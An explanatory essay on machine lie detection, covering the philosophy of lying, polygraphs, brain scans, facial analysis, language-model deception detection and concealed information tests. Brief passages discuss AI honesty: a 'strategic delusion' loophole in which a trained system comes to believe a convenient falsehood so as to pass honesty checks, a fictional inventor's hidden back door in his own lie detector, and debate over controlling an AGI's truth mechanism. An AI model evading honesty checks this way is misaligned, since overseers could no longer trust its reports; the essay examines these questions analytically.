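# Machines That Check Honesty, and How to Check the Machines

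## What it would mean for a machine to check honesty

Machine honesty checking is the use of a device or computer program to find out whether a speaker believes what they are saying. A PBS programme recounts how three researchers in the first decades of the twentieth century claimed they could detect lies by monitoring signs in the body. In the programme, the historian Ken Alder describes the method's appeal to people as the idea that a machine that "itself can't be corrupted" would settle guilt or innocence. Later proposals replace the bodily signs with brain activity, and the human examiner with a trained program. The speaker can also be an AI model, since researchers can record what goes on inside one. All of these proposals face the same two problems, which are how to infer a belief from the outside and how to justify trusting the result.

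Suppose a member of a parliamentary committee asks a foreign minister whether she has made a secret agreement with a neighbouring government, and she answers, "I have no secret agreement." A machine then reports whether she believes her answer. The machine is the verifier, the term for any person, device or program that judges whether a statement is honest. The minister is the subject, the one whose honesty is being judged.

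Several things have to go right before anyone can use the answer to a question, starting with the wording of the question. If the minister reached an unwritten understanding over dinner, she may not consider it an agreement, and can then honestly deny having made one. The machine also needs a statement to check. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies only by making a statement, so a minister who refuses to answer isn't lying, whatever she is hiding. Silence counts as a statement only where people have settled in advance what it means. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror, Eric Luis Meza, was guilty of perjury because he stayed silent and didn't raise his hand, which in that courtroom meant answering no.

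While the minister speaks, instruments record a signal. The infallible lie detector in James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine* (1996) measures a combination of electrical activity and blood flow in the brain, according to Reason's *A Truth Machine* (2001). Neither of these is a belief, so to get from the recording to "she thinks there is an agreement", the builders need earlier recordings of people they knew were lying, and they must assume that the minister's brain behaves like theirs. The result will normally be a matter of degree, so someone also has to set the threshold above which it counts as a lie.

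Then somebody acts on the verdict. The committee might drop its inquiry, or a third country might call off its mobilisation. Halperin thought this last step was where most of the value lay. In a 1998 radio interview, Longhorn Radio Network's *Forum; James Halperin*, he imagined a leader assuring another country that he had no intention of invading it, and argued that making lies impossible mattered less than letting people believe an honest speaker. But an honest speaker benefits only if listeners rely on the machine, and that reliance is also how a wrong verdict does harm.

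### Lies, honest mistakes and accidental truths

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, and truthful if it matches the facts. The minister could say "I have no secret agreement" in four different situations.

| The facts | What she believes | Her statement | Her conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement exists | There is none (true belief) | Sincere and true | Honest |
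| Her deputy signed one in her name without telling her | There is none (false belief) | Sincere and false | Honest, but mistaken |
| She signed one and it is in force | There is one (true belief) | Insincere and false | Lying |
| She signed one, and the other government cancelled it this morning | There is one (false belief) | Insincere and true | Lying |

A perfect verifier clears the minister whose deputy went behind her back, leaving the committee misinformed. It also clears eyewitnesses who are sure of what they saw but wrong. People can deceive themselves too, by coming to believe whatever suits them. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, thought self-deception a bigger worry than conscious lying, which he expected brain scans to catch, when he discussed Halperin's novel on a mailing list (Hanson, 1998).

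A liar can say something true by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which Fascist guards in the Spanish Civil War interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, so he sends the guards to the cemetery, where they happen to find Gris and arrest him. Ibbieta lied, but what he told them was true. A flawless lie detector would have flagged his answer, and the guards would probably have searched somewhere else. A user who treats "she is lying" and "what she says is false" as the same finding can therefore go wrong even when the machine is right.

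Philosophers disagree about whether a lie also requires an intention to deceive. Under the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. Aquinas taught that the intention to deceive was not essential to lying, while some followers of Duns Scotus read Augustine as making it essential. The best modern argument against the requirement is the case of a witness who gives false testimony at a violent criminal's trial because he fears the defendant will otherwise kill him, but who does not intend anyone in the courtroom to believe it. It is hard to deny that he is lying, though some defenders of the requirement reply that he does intend to deceive, because he is concealing evidence. The case of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" supports the requirement. He believes the sentence is false, but if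 he and the visitor both understand it as a polite way of saying "not now", he is not lying under the traditional definition.

Anyone who builds a verifier takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing. A machine that responds to a mismatch between words and belief will flag both the witness and the servant, while one that responds to the effort of misleading somebody may miss both.

Neither machine is well suited to catching a speaker who misleads by telling the truth. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts any statement that its speaker believes false as a lie, and classes true but misleading statements separately as deception. In the stock example from the philosophical literature, John asks his partner Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that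 she went on a date with him the night before. Similarly, if the minister signed with them last December, she could tell the committee "I have signed nothing with them this year" and believe what she said.

Halperin gave his fictional machine a way around this. Adamson (1998), another reader in the mailing-list discussion, recalls that it would "flicker" at a partial truth or a withheld fact, and complains that this makes such a device endlessly more complicated. His complaint is fair, because the machine would have to work out which facts the listener wanted as well as what the speaker believed. Asking a further question is simpler. For AI systems, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests asking the system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. The committee could ask the minister much the same question, and the verifier could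 check a flat yes or no.

### Checking the belief or checking the fact

Evans and colleagues also put the difference between honesty and truthfulness into logical form. Their definitions apply to every statement S that an AI system might make or believe:

- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

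An honest system states only what it believes, and a system free from delusion believes only what is true, so a system that is both is truthful. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, as the minister with the disloyal deputy shows. Truthfulness almost implies honesty, except when a system, like Ibbieta, says something it doesn't believe that happens to be true. A system that believes nothing and never speaks trivially meets all three conditions, so developers also have to ask for useful answers.

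This definition of honesty is a little stricter than a ban on lying. Suppose the minister has no idea whether a deal exists and flatly denies that one does. She fails the test for honesty because she states something she does not believe. She is not lying under the traditional definition, since she does not believe her statement is false, though some philosophers would widen that definition to include her case.

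Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness first. Checking it means comparing a statement with the world, which requires no theory of what it is for an AI system to believe something. A truthfulness standard also closes a loophole they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for stating a convenient falsehood and for passing honesty checks, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Similarly, a company can send out a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be untrue, and she would pass a lie detector test.

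The weakness of this position is that the truth is often unavailable for comparison. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. That standard works for many claims about medicine or law, but it does little to help the committee. If its members could find the document, or get a straight answer from the other government, they would not need a machine that reads the minister's mind. Checking honesty is useful mainly when the speaker knows something that nobody else can look up, and in those cases it is also hardest to learn afterwards whether the machine was right.

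### The vocabulary of error

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris predicted that it would soon become practically impossible to lie about the most important matters. But in *TRUE LIE DETECTION* (2009), he also expected the machines to miss some lies and flag some true statements, and thought that society would come to accept some rate of error, much as it accepts that courts convict some innocent people. Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on quantities with standard names.

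Sensitivity is the share of lies that a verifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags as lies. The base rate is the share of tested statements that are lies, or of tested people who are lying. In the minister's case, it is the share of officials denying a secret agreement who believe they have one. Ground truth is independent knowledge of which statements were lies, and without it nobody can work out the other figures.

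Ground truth is easy to get in some experiments. Reason reports that Lawrence Farwell, the inventor of a brainwave test, claimed to have correctly picked out 17 FBI agents among 21 people. His test looks for recognition of information rather than for lying, and at least one other researcher in the field thinks he greatly overstates what it can do. An outsider could in principle check his score, because whether somebody works for the FBI is a matter of record, but there is no such record of what a minister believes about an unwritten understanding.

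### From a novel to a design question

Halperin, a rare-coin dealer in Dallas, got the idea from a true-crime book about Jeffrey MacDonald, an army doctor convicted of murdering his family. Halperin could not tell whether MacDonald was guilty, and it angered him that no technology could settle the matter. Before he wrote any fiction, he looked into raising money to build a real detector, according to the Dallas Observer's *Nothing But The Truth*. A neuroscientist friend explained the difficulties, and Halperin estimated it would take 25 to 100 years.

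In the novel, the United States of 2004 has passed a law under which a repeat violent offender gets one trial, one quick appeal and immediate execution. Forty thousand people die under the law in its first year, some of them surely innocent, and Congress offers a 25-year patent to whoever can build a perfect lie detector. The first machine is the size of a desk and is used only in criminal courts. Later, a briefcase model screens politicians, immigrants and job applicants, and by the middle of the century people wear the machine on their wrists. Even trying to override it carries a mandatory death penalty.

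The inventor, Pete Armstrong, does override it. He has programmed the prototype to ignore his lies when he silently recites fragments of Walt Whitman's "O Captain! My Captain!" For much of the story he has to hide this from the machine or face execution. The device is flawless for everyone else, so a trial on a million other people would find no errors. Even a perfect accuracy figure would not reveal Armstrong's back door unless the testers happened to test him on a question whose answer they already knew.

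Readers took the premise seriously and argued about how to build such a machine. In the same discussion as Hanson and Adamson, Yudkowsky (1998) guessed that evolution had given people good defences against having their faces and voices read, but none against brain imaging. He suggested that an inventor might train a neural network to recognise the brain activity of lying, though he did not promise that this would work. His approach would move the judgement from a human examiner to a trained program that even the inventor might not understand.

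Eleven years later, the imagined subject was itself an AI. In December 2009, Thomas Buckner (2009) posted *A Thought Experiment* to SL4, a mailing list whose members debated artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with intelligence at or above the human level. He asked them to suppose that they were about to switch on the first AGI, and whether they should build in a tamperproof mechanism that forced it to answer every human question truthfully and to volunteer relevant information rather than mislead by silence. Buckner called this "Eternal Truth Mode". His alternative, "Diagnostic Truth Mode", was the same mechanism with a switch that let humans turn it on and off. He also asked whether one would look for a falsehood in the system's thoughts or in its machine code, who should control the switch, and how to stop anyone from talking that person into turning the mechanism off.

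Bradley Thomas (2009), replying in the same thread, objected that lying has more to do with intention than with falsehood. A worker who tells his boss "it is done", believing that it is not, lies even if a colleague has quietly finished the job. If Thomas is right, a mechanism that compares the AGI's answers with the facts would miss some lies, and the builders need access to what the system believes. Matt Mahoney (2009), also in the thread, doubted that any such mechanism could work. He asked readers to imagine that their dog had created them and forced them to be completely honest with it. They could not explain rabies and vaccination well enough for the dog to make an informed decision without first raising its intelligence to their own. The analogy illustrates well that a sincere answer can still fail to inform the listener. It gives less support to the idea that nobody could catch an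 AGI in a plain lie, for which Mahoney relies on the further claim that people cannot expect to outsmart a more intelligent system.

Neither of them took up Buckner's question about the switch, which Armstrong's secret also raises in the novel. The Dallas Observer quotes one of Halperin's readers, who put a related puzzle to him: scientists and engineers would have to certify the machine, and nobody could use it to prove that the certifiers were telling the truth about it.

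A committee that accepts the verifier's verdict on its minister is also trusting whoever built the verifier, tested it, or can switch it off. This raises the question of who checks them, and why anyone should trust that check more than the minister's own word.

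## Inferring a lie from the body, the brain, the face or the words

The first step in checking a verifier is to identify what it measures, which is never the lie itself. A polygraph records sweating and blood pressure, a brain scanner records blood flow, a camera records small movements of the face, and a text classifier analyzes only the words. The people who build these devices assume that lying affects the liar in some measurable way. It might frighten her because she could be caught, take mental effort because she has to hold back the truth and make something up, or change how she moves and talks. An examiner or a program then infers a lie from the measured effect.

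Honest people can show the same effect. Suppose the minister's heart speeds up when the committee asks about a secret agreement. She may be lying, but she may also be honest and aware that the question could end her career, or struggling to remember what she promised over dinner.

A reaction is useful evidence of lying only if liars show it much more often than honest speakers do under the same questioning. If 80% of liars have a racing heart, it is useful evidence when 20% of honest speakers have one too, but almost useless when 70% do. A machine that relied on it would catch 80% of lies in both cases, so a sensitivity figure is not useful without the false positive rate.

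### How well people do without a machine

People are poor at spotting lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo that put people's average accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% by chance. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) notes that professionals who assess credibility are also unreliable, yet confident in their ability.

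Part of the explanation is truth bias, the tendency to believe a speaker whether or not she is honest. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) reports an experiment in which people judged 59% to 64% of statements true and were right only 50% to 53% of the time. Truth bias makes sense in daily life, where most of what people hear is honest and doubting all of it would be exhausting, but it is a handicap in an experiment where half the statements are lies.

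People detect lies more accurately when they use a method. In content analysis, a trained coder scores a transcript for features that theory links to real memories, such as sensory detail. Loconte and colleagues cite meta-analyses that put the accuracy of this approach at about 70%. Interviewers can also make lying harder by adding to the speaker's mental load, which raises accuracy from 56% in a standard interview to 71%. A machine that scores 60% is therefore more accurate than an unaided listener but less accurate than a trained coder.

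### The polygraph

The polygraph measures breathing, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. None of these has a level that indicates lying, since some people are nervous about everything. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to different questions, most often using the comparison-question test.

Suppose someone has stolen cash from an office safe. The examiner asks each employee a relevant question, "Did you take the money from the safe?", and a comparison question, such as "Before you worked here, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" Almost everyone has, but the examiner sets up the question so that people will want to deny it. In theory, the thief worries more about the relevant question, while an innocent employee worries more about the comparison question because she is lying or unsure about her answer. The examiner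 then scores the charts. A stronger reaction to the relevant question counts as deception, a stronger reaction to the comparison question counts as honesty, and similar reactions are inconclusive.

Comparing reactions to the two questions works better than watching for a racing heart, because a person who is tense throughout will react to both, and the comparison cancels out much of that tension. It does not cancel out a fear of the relevant question alone. An innocent employee who is the main suspect has good reason to dread the question about the safe, since she could lose her job if her answer is wrongly judged a lie.

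The standard assessment of the evidence is the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which a committee reviewed the research, focusing particularly on security screening. The committee cited evidence that truthful people can react the way examiners expect liars to react if they belong to a stigmatised group, or if those around them believe they are guilty. Higher stakes might make the test more accurate by frightening the guilty more, or less accurate by frightening the innocent. The committee could not tell which, because hardly any laboratory studies had involved serious stakes.

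The committee measured accuracy using 57 studies that met its minimum standards. Fifty were laboratory studies covering 3,099 examinations, typically of students, military trainees and other volunteers, some of whom had committed a mock crime. The other seven covered 582 examinations from the case files of police forces and polygraph examiners.

The National Research Council committee summarised each set of results with an accuracy index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person's. An index of 1 means that the test separates liars from honest people perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. The median index was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. Within the laboratory results, the median was 0.85 for comparison-question tests and 0.88 for tests of whether a person recognises details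 of the crime, a difference that could be due to chance.

At an index of 0.86, the share of people the polygraph classifies correctly depends on how strong a reaction the examiner requires before calling someone deceptive and on how many of the people tested are lying, so it need not be 86%. Results also varied widely between studies. At a threshold that wrongly accused about 10% of honest people, the polygraph caught every liar in some studies and only 43% of them in others. The committee looked for an explanation in the studies' size, quality and funding but found none. Accuracy was no higher in later studies than in earlier ones, and if anything was slightly lower.

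The committee concluded that tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It also thought that the figures behind this conclusion were too high, because laboratory examiners work under ideal conditions, question people soon after the event and know that each person either did it or did not.

Field studies overstate the polygraph's accuracy in a different way, because they tend to leave out its errors. Researchers often rely on confessions to learn who was guilty, and examiners press people who fail the test to confess. A guilty person who fails may then confess and be counted as a correct result. A guilty person who passes usually goes home, so nobody learns that the test was wrong and the case never enters the study. An innocent person who fails and keeps denying the crime may also be left out, because there is no proof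 of guilt or innocence.

Screening employees is harder than investigating a theft because the examiner has no incident to ask about. The examiner must ask a general question, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee may not know whether some half-remembered conversation counts. The relevant question then resembles a comparison question, which blurs the contrast that the method relies on. The committee thought screening was almost certainly less accurate than specific investigations, and because spies are rare, a failed test is even weaker evidence. People who try to beat a polygraph can also reduce its accuracy, at least under some laboratory conditions.

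A polygraph can still be useful to an interrogator if the suspect believes it works, and this benefit would be just as large if the machine measured nothing. In one often-told story, the "lie detector" was a photocopier that produced preprinted pages reading "He's lying", and it drew confessions from guilty people who thought it worked. The National Research Council acknowledged that polygraph screening might deter wrongdoing or prompt admissions for the same reason.

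The committee expected only modest gains from better polygraphs. People can sweat because they fear being caught or because they fear being falsely accused, and measuring the sweat more precisely doesn't reveal which fear caused it.

### Brain scans

Brain imaging seemed to avoid this problem because it could look for the mental effort of lying instead of the fear. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which indicate which parts of the brain are more active than usual. The psychiatrist Daniel Langleben came to the idea while researching a drug for children with attention deficit disorder at Stanford. He found that the children had more trouble than others holding back the truth. He reasoned that if the truth comes to mind by default, a liar has to suppress it, and the scanner might detect the extra activity.

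In his first study, published in the early 2000s, Langleben gave male college students a playing card and put them in a scanner, where a computer asked them about cards. He told them to lie only when a truthful answer would reveal the card they held. They were paid $20 for taking part and promised more if they deceived the computer. When the students lied, activity rose in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the anterior cingulate, regions that help hold back responses and monitor conflict.

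This was a difference between averages, but a lie detector has to work on one person. Men are taller than women on average, yet nobody could reliably work out a stranger's sex from their height. In 2005 Langleben and his colleagues published a study in which they tried to tell lies from truths in individual subjects. In studies of this sort, researchers scan people while they give answers that the researchers know to be true or false. They then fit a statistical rule to the patterns of brain activity and use it to classify new scans. Researchers have claimed accuracy as high as 90% in some fMRI studies, well above what people achieve by listening.

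It is less clear what those studies detected. The students lied about a card that mattered to nobody, because an experimenter had told them to. Whether that counts as lying depends on whether lying requires an intention to deceive, which is disputed. The scanner might have picked up only the effort of following an awkward instruction. The brain regions involved are also active when a person resists any habitual response, chooses between answers or searches her memory.

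Lies made up on the spot also produce different patterns of brain activity from rehearsed ones. This is a problem for the parliamentary committee, because its minister has probably rehearsed. If she has practised her denial for a month, it may come easily. An honest minister who is trying to decide whether a dinner conversation amounted to an agreement could be working much harder, and a scanner that measures effort would then flag the wrong minister.

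Brain scanning also has considerable practical limits. The subject has to lie still and answer yes or no, and people with claustrophobia or certain implants cannot go into the scanner. Researchers have mostly studied cooperative volunteers and seldom the addicts, teenagers and elderly people whom the police question. Two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, sold scans to private clients despite these limits. The results are also ambiguous, because scans look for signs of effort rather than fear, and research has not shown that effort is specific to liars.

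### Faces at the border

A camera is cheaper than a scanner, and the subject only has to sit in front of it. Automated face reading is based on the theory that liars feel fear or guilt and show these emotions in micro-expressions, facial movements that last a fraction of a second and that most observers miss. This adds a step to the inference, because the lie must produce an emotion, the emotion must show on the face, and the program must read the face correctly. Even Paul Ekman, the psychologist who did most to popularise micro-expressions, warns that an innocent person may be apprehensive and appear guilty.

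A team at Manchester Metropolitan University built the best-known system, Silent Talker, between 2000 and 2002. A camera films the subject during an interview. Software tracks many small facial movements, converts each short stretch of video into a list of numbers, and passes the list to an artificial neural network, a program trained on earlier recordings to classify each stretch as truthful or deceptive.

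Silent Talker's neural network learns which movements separate recordings of people lying from recordings of people telling the truth. Its inventors counted it as an advantage that no human examiner has to decide which movements matter, but the network will use whatever separates the two sets of recordings, whether or not it relates to lying. Silent Talker has never exceeded about 80% accuracy, and independent evidence that reading micro-expressions improves on other methods is lacking.

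The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project that adapted technology for detecting lies from facial movements to question travellers at its borders. The method is poorly suited to borders because honest travellers may be tired, unsure of the language or frightened of officials, some with good reason because of the countries they come from. When journalists from The Intercept tried the system in 2019, it wrongly reported that a truthful traveller was lying. One false alarm cannot establish an error rate, but academic critics made the more basic objection that the project was based on a misunderstanding of what people do when they lie. If no facial movement reliably accompanies lying, neither a larger trial nor a better camera will make the system work.

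### Asking a language model

Language models may remove the need for special equipment. A user gives the model a transcript or recording and asks whether the speaker is lying. The model's training data includes a vast amount of text about liars, and unlike a polygraph, the model can explain its answer.

In a Michigan State University project, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments to test how well AI can detect lies. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* describes how gemini-1.5-flash, a small Google model from 2024, took on invented identities, or personas, and judged whether people in recordings were lying. The university's account, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), reports more than 19,000 of these artificial participants.

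In one experiment, the personas judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths, a balanced accuracy of about 53%. They called 80.5% of honest statements lies, nearly the same rate as for actual lies. A verdict of "lie" therefore carried almost no information, although a vendor could truthfully advertise that a device with these results catches six lies out of seven.

The model's bias depended on the setting. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, the model judged that more than three quarters of the people interrogated about cheating had cheated and were lying about it. When people talked about their feelings towards friends, it judged 71.7% of statements true. Its accuracy was highest here, at 57.7%. The model was most likely responding to the situation and using little information from the speaker, because an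 interrogation suggests guilt and a chat about friends does not.

Its worst result came from a set of interviews in which human judges score over 70%. When the researchers made the proportion of liars realistic, its accuracy fell to 15.9%, because it labeled nearly everyone a liar and few people were lying.

Other models err in the opposite direction. In Markowitz and Hancock's tests, models judged between 67% and 99% of statements true, which makes them more trusting than people. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models were less trusting than the ordinary ones but still more trusting than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on truths and badly on lies. A developer could correct either bias by telling the model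 to be more or less suspicious, but that would only exchange one kind of error for the other and would not help the model tell truths from lies.

Miah and colleagues tested several models on three widely used collections of statements. They showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, up to ten labelled examples from the same collection before it judged each new statement, and compared it with models they had trained for the task.

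| Material | How the researchers decided who was lying | GPT-4o | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 video clips from real trials | By the outcome of the trial | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| 320 videos of people describing someone they like or dislike | They had told the speakers when to lie | 55.7% | 67.9% |
| 1,600 hotel reviews | They had paid people to write the fake ones | 74.5% | 92.3% |

The second column largely explains the other two. In the trial clips, a defendant's testimony counts as a lie after a guilty verdict and as true after an acquittal or exoneration. A score of 80% therefore means that a model agreed with the courts, which sometimes make mistakes, 80% of the time. The videos about acquaintances have much better ground truth because the researchers knew which speakers they had asked to lie. On those videos, GPT-4o did about as well as an average person.

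The models' explanations help show why. They relied on signs people commonly associate with lying, such as vagueness, hesitation and a lack of detail. Meta's Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 of the videos about acquaintances and judged the speaker to be lying each time, but in 11 of them the speaker was telling the truth. One honest speaker had said that he and his friends stopped seeing someone for "that whole reason" without ever spelling the reason out, as people do in ordinary conversation. Like a racing heart, vagueness is an unreliable sign of lying because honest people show it too.

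The general-purpose models still did poorly when given video. Two that worked from images alone scored between 50% and 52%. One of them described a woman at a table as making few hand gestures, but the clip's annotators had recorded complex movements of both hands. Miah and colleagues attribute this partly to how few frames per second such models process. Networks that they trained on the clips did much better on the trials, but on the videos where speakers lied on instruction, the same kind of network scored only 54% from the images.

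### Whether the results hold on new material

A detector for a parliament or a police force would have to work on people and topics its developers had never seen. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes one of the strongest recent systems, which combines language with sound and video. The system scored 87.8% on the trial clips, but when its developers trained it on two other collections and tested it on a third, it scored between 57% and 63%, depending on which collection they held back, and averaged 60%. That average was eight percentage points higher than their starting model's, which was close to guessing.

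*SVC 2026* (2026), written by the organisers of a public competition in deception detection, also says that models trained on laboratory recordings often fail in real settings, where people behave differently and recording conditions vary.

Much more evidence exists for text alone. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research and pooled the results of 3,653 models that judged written or transcribed statements. They estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% for material that is half lies and half truths, which is far better than unaided human judgement and close to what trained coders achieve by hand. Testing a model on a different dataset lowered its predicted accuracy by 4.7 points on average, but some drops were much larger. In earlier studies, a model that had learned to spot false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's intentions. Fewer than a quarter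 of the models in the review had been tested on any independent dataset.

More sophisticated models brought little benefit. Moderate-sized language models trained specifically on deception did 3.5 points better than simple statistical methods, while large language models, mostly just prompted with a question, did 1.2 points worse. Loconte and colleagues infer from the agreement between human and automated methods that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%. The data do not establish a ceiling, because an average over thousands of uneven studies is not an upper limit. The review's literature search ended in March 2025, so it does not show how later models perform. Still, the review gives good reason to doubt that a bigger model alone will solve the problem, because the largest differences in reported accuracy came from how researchers collected and labelled their data.

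Only 36 of the 289 reports in the review used statements that someone could check, such as descriptions of an object or video that the researchers also had. Most of the others assumed that people had lied when told to, or relied on somebody's opinion about who was lying. The most common material was a collection of hotel reviews, used in about a quarter of the reports. The genuine reviews came from customers on sites such as TripAdvisor and Yelp, and researchers hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write the fake ones. Because the lies and truths came from different groups of writers, a program that had learned only to tell those groups apart would score very well at detecting lies.

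## Testing what a person knows and decoding what a person thinks

Polygraphs, lie-detecting brain scans and text classifiers all look for effects of lying. Other machines try to detect what a person knows or thinks. A recognition test checks whether she knows a fact, such as what a thief took from a safe, while a thought decoder converts a recording of her brain activity into words. Both are called mind-reading, but to detect a lie, someone must compare the result with what the person says. A suspect who recognises the stolen necklace has lied only if she claimed to know nothing about it.

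### The concealed information test

Suppose someone has stolen a diamond necklace and the police have kept secret what was taken. The examiner shows each suspect the names of five pieces of jewellery in random order: a necklace, a watch, a bracelet, a brooch and a ring. To an innocent suspect these are five comparable valuables, but the thief recognises the necklace, and recognition produces a stronger physical response, which the examiner can measure in sweat, breathing, heartbeat or brain waves. Psychologists call this the concealed information test and have studied it for half a century, according to *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*, which uses a similar example.

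An innocent suspect has no special reason to fear the word "necklace", as she might a polygraph examiner's question about the crime, because she doesn't know that it matters more than "watch".

It also lets the examiner calculate how often an innocent suspect would look guilty by chance. If the five items are equally striking to someone who knows nothing about the crime, a test using only the necklace would implicate 20% of innocent people, so examiners use several details. With four details, each hidden among four false alternatives, the probability that an innocent suspect responds most strongly to the real item at least three times is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴, or about 2.7%. This calculation fails if the examiner chooses alternatives that make the real item stand out to anyone, such as cheap watches alongside a diamond necklace.

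Brain-wave versions of the test rely on the P300, a rise in voltage that usually begins about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and significant. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures it with electrodes on the scalp. According to *Item Roles Explored in a Modified P300-Based CTP Concealed Information Test*, an odd item in a regular sequence evokes a P300, and rarer items evoke larger ones.

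In a typical design, the necklace makes up 15% of what appears on the screen and the four irrelevant items together make up 70%. The remaining 15% is a "target", an item that the suspect must respond to by pressing a special button, mainly to show that she is paying attention. Each irrelevant item appears about as often as the necklace, so only the target stands out to an innocent suspect, while the thief also recognizes the necklace. A single P300 is hard to see among the brain's other electrical activity, so the examiner shows every item many times, averages the recordings, and checks whether the average response to the necklace is reliably larger than the response to the irrelevant items.

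The test works well in laboratories. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a meta-analysis in which such tests caught 83% of people with the hidden knowledge and wrongly flagged 4% of those without it. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports an average effect of 1.55 standard deviations across 80 laboratory studies of the sweat response, with 5,198 participants. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person with the knowledge would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 86% of the time. That is close to the National Research Council's figure for recognition tests.

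Real cases are harder because a burglar who grabs a bag in the dark may never learn that it held a necklace, and an innocent suspect may have heard about the necklace from a police officer. The thief can also weaken the test by giving an irrelevant item a private meaning, for example by secretly wiggling a toe whenever "watch" appears. The watch then evokes its own P300, so its contrast with the necklace shrinks. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes the Complex Trial Protocol, a variant developed by the psychologist J. Peter Rosenfeld and his colleagues that makes this trick harder.

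The parliamentary committee that doubts the foreign minister would have a more basic problem, because its members would already need to know some details of a secret agreement to test whether she recognises them. They could list ten cities where she might have signed it and see whether she responds differently to one, but she might do so because her daughter lives there. Even a clear response to the right city would show only that she recognises it as significant, perhaps because she read about the meeting in an intelligence briefing on somebody else's agreement.

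### Brain fingerprinting and BEOS

Lawrence Farwell and the psychologist Emanuel Donchin published an early P300 test for concealed information in 1991, and Farwell later promoted the method as "brain fingerprinting". *Brain fingerprinting classification concealed information test detects US Navy military medical information* (Farwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of experts in military medicine and non-experts. Participants pressed buttons as phrases appeared on a screen, some of them meaningful only to the experts. The researchers could reliably establish who had the relevant knowledge, as with the FBI agents Farwell claimed to have picked out. But the result concerns professional knowledge built up over years, which is probably easier to detect than a detail that a frightened burglar glimpsed once.

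Farwell reported 100% accuracy in his published work. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012), in *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, called his review of the field misleading and said it misrepresented the technique's scientific status. One of these critics, Donchin, had been Farwell's co-author in 1991. Farwell and a colleague published a reply defending the accuracy claims and their procedures. The critics have the better case for caution, because a perfect score from the inventor's own studies needs confirmation from laboratories with no stake in the result, and the wider research on concealed information tests reports many errors.

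An Iowa district court admitted brain-fingerprinting evidence in 2001. That year, the US General Accounting Office surveyed federal agencies and found that they doubted the method would be much use in their work. When examiners screen staff, they have no particular incident to ask about, which is also a problem with the polygraph.

Indian police have gone further with a related method, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature (BEOS) profiling, which the neuroscientist C. R. Mukundan developed. The suspect wears EEG electrodes and doesn't have to answer. The examiner presents statements about the crime, such as "I opened the safe", and software searches the EEG for signs of what its developers call experiential knowledge. They claim that the brain responds differently to an event the person took part in than to one she has only read or heard about.

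If true, this would solve the problem of the talkative police officer, since an innocent suspect who had only heard about the necklace would pass. But the claim is much stronger than the one behind the concealed information test, so it needs stronger evidence. Critics object that BEOS lacks published validation and that there is no scientific consensus that it works. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste argues that memory and imagination have no clear boundary in the brain. If so, a suspect who has spent weeks picturing the crime she is accused of might get the same result as someone who was there. Police have nevertheless used BEOS in more than 700 investigations, and it contributed to a woman's murder conviction in 2008. India's Supreme Court later ruled it inadmissible.

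### Turning brain recordings into words

A recognition test can only check facts the examiner already has in mind, while a decoder might reveal something nobody thought to ask about. To build a decoder, researchers record people's brain activity while they hear, read or type words the researchers know. They then train a program to link the recordings to the words and test it on new recordings.

The result of a decoding test depends heavily on how new the recordings are to the program. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that some ways of dividing the data allow the same sentences into both training and testing. A program can then succeed by matching a recording to a familiar sentence. Holding back an entire story from training is a better test, because the program has to recover language it has never processed.

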